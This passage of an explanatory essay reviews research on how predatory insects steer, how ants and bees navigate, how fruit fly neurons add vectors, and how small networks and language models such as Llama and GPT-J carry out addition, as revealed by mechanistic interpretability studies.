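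The best value of N was about 3 for robber flies, which lets a pursuer reach a steadily moving target with the least steering effort. For killer flies it was about 1.5. At their short range the line of sight swings ten times as fast, and a simulated killer fly with the robber fly's settings overcorrected and took a longer route. So one rule with two settings covers both species, and it doesn't require the prey's size, speed or distance.

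Fabian and colleagues' data rule out pure pursuit much more firmly than they single out proportional navigation as its replacement. The researchers fitted N to each flight and left out the take-off, the last centimetre and all abandoned attacks (36% for robber flies and 43% for killer flies). They compared proportional navigation only with other reactive rules. One of these, keeping a fixed lead, did almost as well for killer flies chasing fruit flies, at 54% against 57%, and they rejected it partly on other grounds. They concede that a constant-bearing controller with damping would be harder to exclude, and prefer proportional navigation because it is simpler.

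A correlation between an animal's turning and the rotation of its line of sight to a target can also mislead. Varennes, Krapp and Viollet (2020), in *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly*, filmed male blowflies chasing dummy females and found a correlation of 0.7, which suggests proportional navigation. But in their model of the steering, proportional navigation contributed almost nothing, and the angle to the target accounted for nearly all of the turning. An animal that keeps pointing at its target has to turn whenever the line of sight turns, so the correlation appears under either rule.

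Robber flies also make a manoeuvre that the constant bearing strategy doesn't predict. In 22 of the 63 constant-speed attacks that Wardill and colleagues analysed, a fly on a nearly perfect head-on course arched backwards when it came within about 29 centimetres of the bead, then matched the bead's speed. The detour took 132 milliseconds on average, or 27% of the whole flight. Flying in the same direction and at the same speed as the bead probably makes it easier to grab, but nobody knows what triggers the manoeuvre.

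Killer flies are much less successful when they attack downwards. *Gravity and active acceleration limit the ability of killer flies* (Rossoni, Fabian and colleagues, 2021) reports 44 dives from the ceiling of a box, 41 of which missed. The flies kept beating their wings on the way down, picked up too much speed and could not turn sharply enough. Proportional navigation reproduced these dives once the researchers limited the simulated fly's sideways acceleration to what a real fly can achieve. A predator that accounted for gravity when planning its dive would presumably have slowed down.

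### Dragonflies and trout

Dragonflies catch most of what they chase. Biologists had assumed that they did it simply by holding their prey at a constant angle, like a guided missile, according to HHMI, the research institute behind the study that challenged this view. In that study, published in *Nature* at the end of 2014, Matteo Mischiati and colleagues stuck tiny reflective markers on dragonflies' heads and bodies and used motion capture to track them as they chased fruit flies or beads.

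The dragonflies often turned when the prey had not changed course. They were lining their bodies up with its flight path to approach it from below. During each of these turns, the head rotated the opposite way, which kept the prey's image from sweeping across the dragonfly's eye. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* (Bomphrey, Nakata and colleagues, 2016) puts the head's lag at about 4 milliseconds. A dragonfly takes around 50 milliseconds to react to a turn by its prey, so it must be predicting how its own movement will shift the image rather than waiting to see the image slip. The head also compensates for the changing positions of the two animals, which suggests that the dragonfly extrapolates the prey's motion too.

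This timing is good evidence that head control involves prediction. The evidence about steering is less direct because it rests on how the body's turns follow from the angle between head and body. Fabian and colleagues point out that a fly could use prediction to keep its gaze on the prey and still steer by proportional navigation, with the rotation of its gaze as the input. The flight path alone wouldn't show which steering strategy the animal uses. Bomphrey and colleagues report that hundreds of captures fit proportional navigation no better than several other strategies. In *Interception from a Dragonfly Neural Network Model*, Chance built a simulated dragonfly that predicts the effect of its own turns, and its final approaches looked very much like proportional navigation.

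Dragonflies also take shortcuts before they leave the perch. A small insect nearby and a large one far away can look the same size, and only the nearby one may be worth chasing. Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, considered whether dragonflies judge distance from how the image shifts when they move their heads. To tell prey at 35 centimetres from prey at 60, they would have to detect a difference of 10 degrees per second during a head movement of about 1,000 degrees per second. They don't seem to use this cue. They take off if the prey's apparent size and speed fall within a certain combined range, which favours catchable prey, and they time the take-off for when the prey will pass overhead. A dragonfly therefore uses a rough rule to choose its prey and an internal model to follow it in the same hunt.

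The most direct test of whether hunting animals react or predict comes from fish. In *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier studies mostly used targets on smooth paths, where slightly outdated information is nearly as good as a forecast. They projected a dark spot above rainbow trout in a flow tank and made it change direction suddenly when a fish was close. The trout came within 1.5 centimetres of the spot in about 92% of 112 trials, despite a 42-millisecond delay between seeing and moving.

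Proportional navigation could not match that. The simulated fish responded too weakly to the sudden turn when N was low and swerved too far when N was high. The model that worked extrapolates the target's motion in a straight line, allows for the fish's own recent movements, and turns the fish towards where the target should be now. It predicts only across the 42-millisecond delay and does not compute a meeting point. The same may not hold for robber flies, whose behaviour has not been compared with this kind of model.

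### How desert ants get home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* forage on North African salt pans that have almost no landmarks. An ant may wander more than a hundred metres from its nest, find a dead insect and run straight back. It does this by path integration, keeping a running sum of the distances and directions it has travelled. If an ant walks 10 metres north and then 5 metres east, the sum is 11.2 metres at 26.6 degrees east of north. To get home, the ant runs that distance in the opposite direction.

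Moving the ants shows how far they depend on the sum. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) reports that if a researcher picks up an ant at a feeder and puts it down at its own nest entrance, it runs off in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeder, even though it can smell the nest and meet its nestmates. *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* explains that when an ant has followed its sum to the end without finding the nest, it searches in widening loops around that spot.

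The directions come mainly from the sky, including the pattern of polarised light. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested whether the distances come from the ant's steps. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel to a feeder, then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts made of pig bristles and cut other ants' legs to stumps. Each group had 25 ants, and the researchers noted where the ants began searching for the nest on the way back.

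| Ants | Legs changed at the feeder | Both trips on changed legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | no change made |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The last column shows that the errors vanished when the ants later walked both ways on their new legs, so the operation had not simply made them clumsy or confused. They had missed earlier because they took the right number of strides at the wrong length.

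The numbers fit less well for the ants on stilts, which overshot by half though their strides were only 14% longer. Wittlinger and colleagues accounted for most of the difference by assuming that these ants ran much faster than normal and so took even longer strides, but the ants they timed were slightly slower than normal. "Step counting" is also a simplification. *The desert ant odometer* (2007), a follow-up by the same team, concludes that the mechanism takes account of stride length and walking speed. Ants also measure distance by the visual flow of the ground beneath them.

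Even if an ant measured distance and direction perfectly, we still wouldn't know how it combines them to find its way home. In 1988 Martin Müller and Wehner guided ants through channels with a sharp bend and then let them run home in the open. The ants set off in slightly the wrong direction, tending to cut back across the first leg of the outward trip, and the error varied systematically with the bend. Random mistakes would have scattered the ants to both sides, so Müller and Wehner concluded that ants do not add distances and directions exactly.

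They proposed that the ant keeps an average direction and adjusts it with every step. The simplest version weights each direction by the distance walked. For the trip of 10 metres north and 5 metres east, that gives (10 × 0 + 5 × 90) ÷ 15, or 30 degrees, instead of the correct 26.6. This works tolerably for gentle bends but goes badly wrong if the ant doubles back. After 10 metres north and 5 metres south the average is 60 degrees, although the ant is still due north of its nest. Their full rule therefore gives less weight to steps that point backwards. If δ is the angle in degrees between the new step and the average direction, and l is the distance from the nest, the average direction changes by

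k × δ × (180 − δ) × (180 + δ) ÷ l

where k is a constant chosen to fit the ants' errors. The change is zero for a step straight ahead and for a step straight back, as it should be. Exact addition would use the sine of δ, which this formula roughly imitates with multiplication alone. Lee and Kim (2013), in *Neural population coding of movement direction for path integration*, note that the rule fits the two-leg experiments well.

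That makes it a possible algorithm for the ant, but other algorithms can produce the same kind of error. Lee and Kim also mention that ants underestimate how far they have walked, especially on longer trips, as if earlier steps were fading from memory. An ant that added perfectly but remembered the 10-metre leg as 8 metres would judge itself to be 32 degrees east of north, which is wrong in the same direction. So the systematic errors are good evidence against flawless addition, but they don't establish which imperfect method the ant uses.

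### Do bees have a map?

An animal with a cognitive map remembers where places lie relative to one another, so it can plan a route it has never taken. Biologists have argued since the 1980s over whether honeybees have one. In 1986 James Gould reported that he had caught bees as they left the hive for a feeder and released them at a different site, and that they headed directly for the feeder, which they could not see. Fred Dyer repeated the experiment in 1991 with a release site in a quarry, where the bees could not see the landmarks along their usual route. They set off in the compass direction they would have flown from the hive, which suggested that Gould's bees had recognised a familiar view.

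Better tracking revived the idea that bees use a map. Randolf Menzel and colleagues followed displaced bees by radar in 2005. The bees first flew the course they had been on when caught, then searched, and then flew fast and straight to the hive, or to the feeder and then the hive. They began these straight flights all around the area, too far from their goal to see it.

The simpler explanation is that a bee remembers many separate places, each with a vector giving the direction and distance home. When it recognises a place, it follows that vector. Holk Cruse and Wehner showed in 2011 that a simulated insect with such memories and no map could reproduce much of the behaviour that people had taken as evidence of a map. James Cheeseman, Menzel and colleagues replied in 2014 by anaesthetising bees for several hours, which set back their internal clocks and misaligned their sun compass. If bees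 rely on stored vectors and read them by the sun, these bees should have flown home in the wrong direction. After an initial error, they got home as quickly and accurately as other bees. Allen Cheung and colleagues answered that bees can also take their bearings from the landscape, so a stored vector would still work without the sun.

Voegeli and colleagues have shown that ants can take shortcuts using path integration alone, so shortcuts are not the decisive test they once seemed to be. They trained ants to visit two feeders, 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest, along separate channels whose walls hid the surroundings. Then they removed one feeder and opened a channel leading from its position towards the other. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on the side of the second feeder, while ants that knew only one feeder split evenly. The ants' searches also missed the true position by roughly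 the amount their restricted view of the sky should have caused. An ant that remembers both feeders as vectors from the nest can get from one to the other by subtracting the vectors, without remembering anything in between.

In 2023 Zhengwei Wang, Menzel and colleagues took bees that had learned about a feeder only from another bee's dance and released them away from the hive. The bees' flights were biased towards the feeder's real location, where they had never been. Menzel's group sees this as strong support for a map. But a bee could head towards the feeder without a map if it recognised the release area, remembered that area's vector from the hive, and subtracted it from the vector in the dance.

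Defenders of simpler accounts can appeal to Morgan's canon, the advice not to credit an animal with a higher faculty when a lower one would explain what it does. They can also cite *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, which reports that ants compromise when the familiar scenery and the running sum point in different directions, as one would expect if separate systems each contribute to the steering. But as these accounts let the insect store more places and combine their vectors more freely, they come to allow almost everything a map would. The displacement experiments have ruled out the idea that bees only follow fixed routes, but they haven't settled how bees organise what they know, and more experiments of the same kind may not settle it either.

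### Vector addition in the fruit fly

Researchers have looked for the calculation in the fruit fly's brain. As the fly turns, a patch of active neurons moves around a ring-shaped structure near the brain's centre, following the fly's heading like a compass needle. It does this even in the dark, though less accurately. But to track its position, the fly needs its direction of travel, which can differ from its heading, for example when it sidesteps or the wind pushes it.

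In a 2022 paper in *Nature*, Cheng Lyu, Larry Abbott and Gaby Maimon worked out how the fly gets this, as did Jenny Lu and colleagues in another *Nature* paper that year. Activity across each group of neurons involved forms a wave shaped like a sine curve. The position of the wave's peak represents a direction, and its height represents a speed. Four groups take the heading signal, shift it by fixed angles to the fly's front left, front right, back left and back right, and scale it by how fast the fly is moving along each of those lines. Another layer of neurons adds the four waves together.

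Adding these waves is equivalent to adding vectors. A vector of length 3 pointing north and another of length 4 pointing east can be written as the waves 3 cos x and 4 cos(x − 90°), where x is the position across the neurons. Their sum is 5 cos(x − 53°), which has a height of 5 and peaks at 53 degrees. Drawing the two arrows end to end gives the same length and direction. The fly needs no separate step to look up sines and cosines, because the shape of the wave already contains them.

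Several independent kinds of evidence support this account. The researchers recorded the waves in moving flies, and a map of the fly brain's wiring shows connections with the required shifts. When Lu and colleagues disrupted one of the groups of neurons, walking flies got worse at path integration. Behaviour alone could not have shown this much, because a fly that found its direction of travel in a cruder way might have walked about as well.

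The circuit gives the fly's direction of travel from moment to moment. Neither paper found the neurons that accumulate this signal into a vector home. Still, the circuit weakens one reason for doubting that insects add vectors properly, which was that trigonometry seemed too hard for such a small brain. Ants have a corresponding brain region. If it works the same way, the errors that Müller and Wehner measured may come from a fading memory or an imperfect compass rather than faulty addition.

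## What do small networks trained on exact arithmetic compute?

Researchers can inspect a small artificial network completely, unlike a fly's brain, and if its task is simple enough, they can also try every possible input. They have spent years studying networks that do only exact arithmetic, partly because identifying a system's algorithm should be easiest there, but it has still been hard.

### Adding on a circle

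Most of this work concerns addition modulo p, in which you add two whole numbers, divide by p and keep the remainder. Hours on a clock add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The obvious method is to add the numbers as usual and subtract p if the total is p or more.

Another method is geometric. The numbers 0 to 11 are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with 0 at the top, where a clock has its 12. The number a is 30a degrees clockwise from the top. The cosine of that angle is the point's height above the centre, and the sine is its distance to the right. To add two numbers, you add their angles. You never have to subtract 12, because 390 degrees and 30 degrees are the same place on the circle.

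A network that stores only cosines and sines can still add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 10 o'clock the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is −0.87, and for 3 o'clock they are 0 and 1. The formulas give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the position of 1 o'clock. To turn that position back into a number, the network can score each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between its point and the computed one. The right answer scores highest, at 1.

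When a circle holds many numbers, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. If p is 113, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.998. The network widens this gap by using several circles. Adding one to a number moves its point k places round a circle, and k, called the frequency, differs from circle to circle. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so only the right answer scores high on all of them, and its total is clearly the highest when the network adds up the scores.

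### Trigonometry in a trained network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a network had learned this method through training alone. It was a small, one-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using five circles with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

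The circles were already visible in the embedding, the table of numbers that the network looks up for each input. The embedding could have contained any mixture of 56 frequencies, but only six were present to any significant degree, and the later layers made little use of one of those. The network computed its answer from its neurons' outputs along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five circles. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of the summed angle accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. Individual neurons fit less cleanly, but 433 of the 512 closely followed a formula in a single frequency.

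Ablation gave the best evidence that the network depends on these circles. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network got noticeably worse. When they kept only those frequencies, its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, fell by 70%. A network that relied on memorised answers should have done much worse after the second change.

An observer who assumed that the network adds and then subtracts 113 would be wrong about its general method. Llama 3.1 8B also uses the circles for sums, so they aren't limited to networks trained only on this task.

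Nanda and colleagues' network soon memorised all its training pairs, but it did badly on the other pairs and mastered them only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. When Nanda and colleagues looked back at earlier versions of the network, they found that the circles had been taking over since about pass 1,400. The test scores jumped only after about pass 9,400, as weight decay, a steady pressure on the weights to shrink, cleared away the memorised answers. For about 8,000 passes, a test of competence would not have detected the algorithm that was forming. Barez and colleagues report that a later theory, which treats grokking as a competition between the memorising mechanism and the general one, correctly predicted that a network can also "ungrok" and lose the general method.

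### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method of adding angles the "clock" and asked whether similar networks always learn it. They compared two kinds of transformer trained on addition modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention, which moves information between positions with strengths that depend on the input. These varying strengths let the network multiply one input-dependent quantity by another, as the trigonometric identities require. The other kind had fixed strengths, so its attention could only add the two inputs together.

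Both kinds learned to add perfectly, and both put the numbers on circles. But Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with fixed attention used another procedure, which they called the pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. On the clock face, these are the midpoints for all the pairs that add up to 1:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint from the centre | Distance from the centre |
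|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 |
| 9 and 4 | 195° | 0.26 |
| 8 and 5 | 195° | 0.71 |
| 7 and 6 | 195° | 0.97 |

All six midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each increase of 1 in the sum turns this line by 15 degrees, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices of the circle. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the sum's position on the circle, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. For example, doubling 15 degrees gives 30, and doubling 195 gives 390, which is the same direction as 30.

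The general reason is another pair of identities. If x and y are the two angles, the midpoint is

cos((x − y)/2) × (cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2))

The part in the right-hand brackets is a point at half the summed angle, and the factor in front depends only on how far apart the inputs are. To double the half-angle, the network needs only absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Its neurons can compute these easily because they leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If one neuron receives x and another receives −x, their outputs add up to |x|.

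Write z for the angle of a candidate answer. On each circle, the two procedures give it these scores:

clock: cos(x + y − z)

pizza: |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

The clock and pizza algorithms both give the right answer the highest score, but the pizza's score shrinks when the inputs are far apart on the circle. If the inputs are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7 or 2 and 8 on a clock face, their midpoint is the centre of the circle whatever their sum, so the answer is lost. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, it got only 33% of sums right. It needs other circles, on which the same pairs are closer together.

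Two measures were used to distinguish averaging from multiplication. Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small movements of each input's point. Averaging treats the inputs alike, so the responses should match, while in multiplication the effect of moving one input depends on where the other is. The match was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one. Distance irrelevance measures whether the right answer's score depends on the gap between the inputs, from 0 (the gap explains everything) to 1 (it makes no difference). The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

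Once the researchers had isolated a circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula accounted for 75%. Someone who had considered only the clock formula might have taken the 75% as fairly good support for it.

Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions to find out what leads networks to learn each procedure. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the clock and those with less tended to learn the pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock, presumably because extra width strengthens the layers that add and take absolute values more than it does attention. Some networks seemed to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

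Most of the networks in these experiments fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and about a tenth of the deeper ones had embeddings that formed clean circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left largely unexplained how these networks computed their answers.

### The dispute over shuffled cards

Addition modulo p is the simplest case of a wider family of tasks. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, one operation changes nothing, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. The six ways of rearranging three cards form a group. Swapping the first two cards of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. Both results are among the six rearrangements, but the order of the swaps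 matters, whereas order doesn't matter in addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on seven groups. They looked most closely at the group of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where the network takes two shuffles as input and outputs the single shuffle that combines them. A representation of a group assigns each element a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For a clock face, the matrices are rotations, made of the cosines and sines above. For shuffles, the simplest representation assigns each shuffle a single number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

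Chughtai and colleagues proposed that every network looks up a matrix for each of its two inputs, multiplies the matrices and scores each candidate by how well it matches the product. This would make the circle method a special case. Two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in their main network's scores, and the researchers could recover the product matrices from its neurons. Networks with different random starting weights used different representations, so the researchers concluded that networks learn the same algorithm but differ in the representations they use to carry it out.

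Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, except for the trivial case of +1 and −1. Instead, they found neurons that rule out places where a card could end up. For example, a neuron can detect whether the card in fifth place finishes first. The first shuffle moves that card to some place i, and the second moves the card in some place j to first place, so the fifth card finishes first only if i equals j. One input to the neuron is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on j. The other depends on i in the same way but has the opposite sign, so the two cancel exactly when i equals j. If the neuron is active, the card is certainly not first. Enough of these exclusions leave only one possible shuffle.

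The set of shuffles that send a given card to a given place is an example of a coset. Over 99% of the neurons in the 228 networks that Stander and colleagues trained were at least partly organised by cosets. As their account predicts, accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of one input and stayed at 100% when they reversed both. They could also explain much of the earlier evidence, because counting the cosets that a candidate answer shares with the right answer gives scores that correlate with those from multiplying matrices. They concluded cautiously that "more than one theory can be consistent with observational data".

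The evidence for the coset account was weaker than it seemed. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made the same changes used to test that account to a network that could not have been working by cosets, and the results went in the same direction. So although failing the test would count heavily against the coset account, passing it is much weaker evidence in its favor.

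Wu and colleagues argue that both teams described individual neurons correctly but missed how the neurons fit together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small fixed set of points. For shuffles of four cards, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron built from such points shows the patterns that both teams reported. The account also explains why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results strongly favoured one of two representations of the same size. The favoured one needs a minimum of 25 neurons, and the other needs 100.

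Even this account is incomplete. Wu and colleagues used it to try to prove that each of 100 networks was accurate, and succeeded for only about half. In many of the others, they found neurons that did not behave as the account describes.

### One description for all the variants

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) look for a description abstract enough to cover all these networks. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. On their account, each circle in a network acts like a rough remainder, narrowing the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on that circle. Only the right answer belongs to the sets from all the circles.

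The researchers first expected networks to use exact remainders whenever p has factors. Networks trained on addition modulo 66 did favour frequencies that give exact remainders, but they also used others, so the researchers loosened the theory to allow approximate remainders. A theory loosened to fit the data deserves some suspicion, but this one still makes a testable prediction that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. The trained networks matched that prediction, for both clocks and pizzas. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception, since they use every available frequency.

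Members of the same team then challenged the distinction between clock and pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples. They grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted what each group receives. In both networks, over 99% of the variation for the group they plotted lay in a flat disc, which averaging produces and multiplying doesn't. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

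That claim is probably too strong. The paper's appendix reports that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks also receive the kind of term that multiplication produces. On gradient symmetricity, networks with fixed and ordinary attention differed by 0.78 on a statistical scale where the two most dissimilar designs were 1.35 apart. It seems more likely that all these networks average, and that those with ordinary attention also do some multiplying.

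Their finding also conflicts less with Nanda and colleagues' than it first seems to. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the neurons' inputs, while Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of the summed angle in the neurons' outputs. A network that averages first and then doubles the angle would show both. Nanda and colleagues said only that attention and the neurons together carry out the trigonometry. Zhong and colleagues tied the clock to multiplication by attention.

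Theorists have also asked why training leads to circles. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that for any finite group, each neuron in a simplified network settles on a single representation. This supports Chughtai and colleagues' choice to describe networks in terms of representations, though the proof assumes that neurons square their inputs and that training covers every possible pair. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete inside each neuron, with the starting weights determining which one wins. That would explain why networks that differ only in their random starting weights end up with different circles. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such analyses write the weights in terms of frequencies, and so presuppose some of what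 they set out to explain.

The older accounts were therefore partly right, at different levels of detail, and partly wrong. Good evidence supports the coarse description that networks with circular embeddings combine rough clues from several circles, and the clock and the pizza are both versions of this. For shuffles, Chughtai and colleagues correctly identified which representations the networks use, and Stander and colleagues correctly identified the cosets. But the claims that attention does the multiplying, or that a layer of neurons multiplies whole matrices, are about particular steps, so they can't be defended as more abstract descriptions, and the later evidence counts against them.

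The finer differences can still affect which sums a network gets right. When Zhong and colleagues cut each of their two networks down to its three main circles, the one they called a clock still answered every sum correctly, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91%. It was most likely to fail on pairs of numbers that lie nearly opposite each other.

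## How do language models add two numbers?

The small networks that learned modular addition were trained only on that task. A language model learns addition while being trained to predict all kinds of text, so its method could be anything from a memorised table to an algorithm. Since 2024, several teams have looked for this method in the same few open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the older GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B. One team concluded that these models do arithmetic without an algorithm, and another that they use trigonometry to add.

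### A bag of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Llama 3 8B that answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama reads each whole number up to about 1,000 as a single token, so it produces the answer, 158, in one forward pass. They used activation patching, which replaces activity inside the model with activity from another prompt, in this case an unrelated one such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign, where the neurons in the second half of the network build up the answer.

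To check this circuit, they set each component outside it to that component's average activity and measured how strongly the model still favoured the right answer. On a scale where the intact model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough. This is good evidence of where the model does arithmetic but little evidence of how, since a circuit that carried out column addition could score just as well.

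Nikankin and colleagues found better clues by plotting each neuron's activity for every pair of inputs. Many neurons showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the model's scores for the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore slightly raises the score for the correct answer, 158, along with the scores for 30 wrong answers. If a hypothetical second neuron raised the scores for numbers ending in 8, and a third raised those for numbers from 140 to 165, 158 would be the only number whose score all three raised.

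The researchers listed such patterns and wrote a program that assigned a neuron to a pattern if the prompts that activated it most overlapped enough with the prompts the pattern covers. The program classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts that type covers by an average of 29%, from a baseline of 95%, and reduced accuracy on other prompts less. Removing neurons from several types that applied to a prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply, including in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The researchers concluded that the models use a bag of heuristics, in which each rule adds a little support for an answer and no single procedure controls the rest.

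They found the circuit using only prompts that the model answers correctly. This kept irrelevant components out, but the resulting circuit describes how the model succeeds, and a method's failures are often more revealing. In a follow-up, they compared 50 correct prompts with 50 incorrect ones. If the model failed because the bag lacked rules for some sums, the incorrect prompts should have had fewer matching neurons. On average they had more, although those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. Counting the rules that apply therefore doesn't predict where the model will fail, which is a minor problem for the theory.

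Nikankin and colleagues also examined Pythia at many points during training. The rule-like neurons accumulated gradually and mattered from the earliest version that could do arithmetic well. There was no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism, the way circles replace memorised answers in the small networks. But a general method made of many neurons could also have developed gradually.

The researchers acknowledge that their categories are human ones. They looked for patterns that people find easy to recognise, such as ranges and even numbers, and a model may divide up the task differently.

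### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) started from how models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% of them right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. The researchers studied GPT-J in the most detail because its neurons are simpler than Llama's.

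In GPT-J, the activity for a number varies in waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. You can draw each wave as a circle. The numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position on the circle with period 10, and all odd numbers share a position on the circle with period 2. Another component grows steadily with the number, so you can draw it as a line. Stretching a circle along that line gives a coil like a spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a helix. It describes a number with nine quantities: a cosine and a sine for each of the four circles, and a position on the line.

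Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving the model a sum with a wrong first number, then replacing its activity for that number. Inserting the model's real activity for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix, which has nine quantities, raised it by 7.21. Using the nine directions that captured most of the variation in the activity, without assuming any shape, raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. Removing the helix from the activity hurt addition about as much as removing all of the activity.

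GPT-J adds two numbers by combining the helices that represent them into a helix for their sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the sum's helix, and later layers turn it into an answer. At some layers, nine quantities describing the sum's helix reproduced the effect of the model's actual activations better than 27 general-purpose quantities did.

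They could not find the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles, and they call the method the "Clock" after the one found in small networks. But Zhong and colleagues had used this step to distinguish the clock, which multiplies, from the pizza, which averages. The evidence that GPT-J adds with circles is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it uses the clock method.

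The explanation is incomplete in other ways. The helix did worse than the general-purpose directions on multiplying by 1.5, so GPT-J's representation of numbers must contain something else that the model uses for that task. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

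### Adding by remainders

The strongest evidence about how Llama 3.1 8B combines its circles comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire summarised as a "geometric calculator". The paper locates the addition in layer 18. Just before that layer's neurons act, the activity at the last position holds the two inputs to a question about months separately enough for the researchers to swap either one. Just afterwards, they can no longer cleanly swap the inputs, but they can swap the answer.

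Each circle in this layer handles its own small problem. For 6 + 8, the three smallest circles work like this:

| Divide by | 6 leaves | 8 leaves | The sum leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The numbers that fit all three rows are 4, 14, 24, 34 and so on. The first two rows imply the third, because an even number that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 must end in 4. To choose 14 from the list, the model needs its larger circles, which have periods of 20, 50 and 100. Neighbouring numbers are close together on a large circle, as in the small networks, so a noisy reading could easily confuse 14 with 15 but is much less likely to confuse 14 with 24. The model therefore gets the rough size from the large circles and the exact last digit from the small ones.

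All these periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This may explain why Llama usually answered 14 but sometimes 114 when Feucht and colleagues put its activity from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. They suggest that Llama doesn't represent a hundreds digit for months, which never require one.

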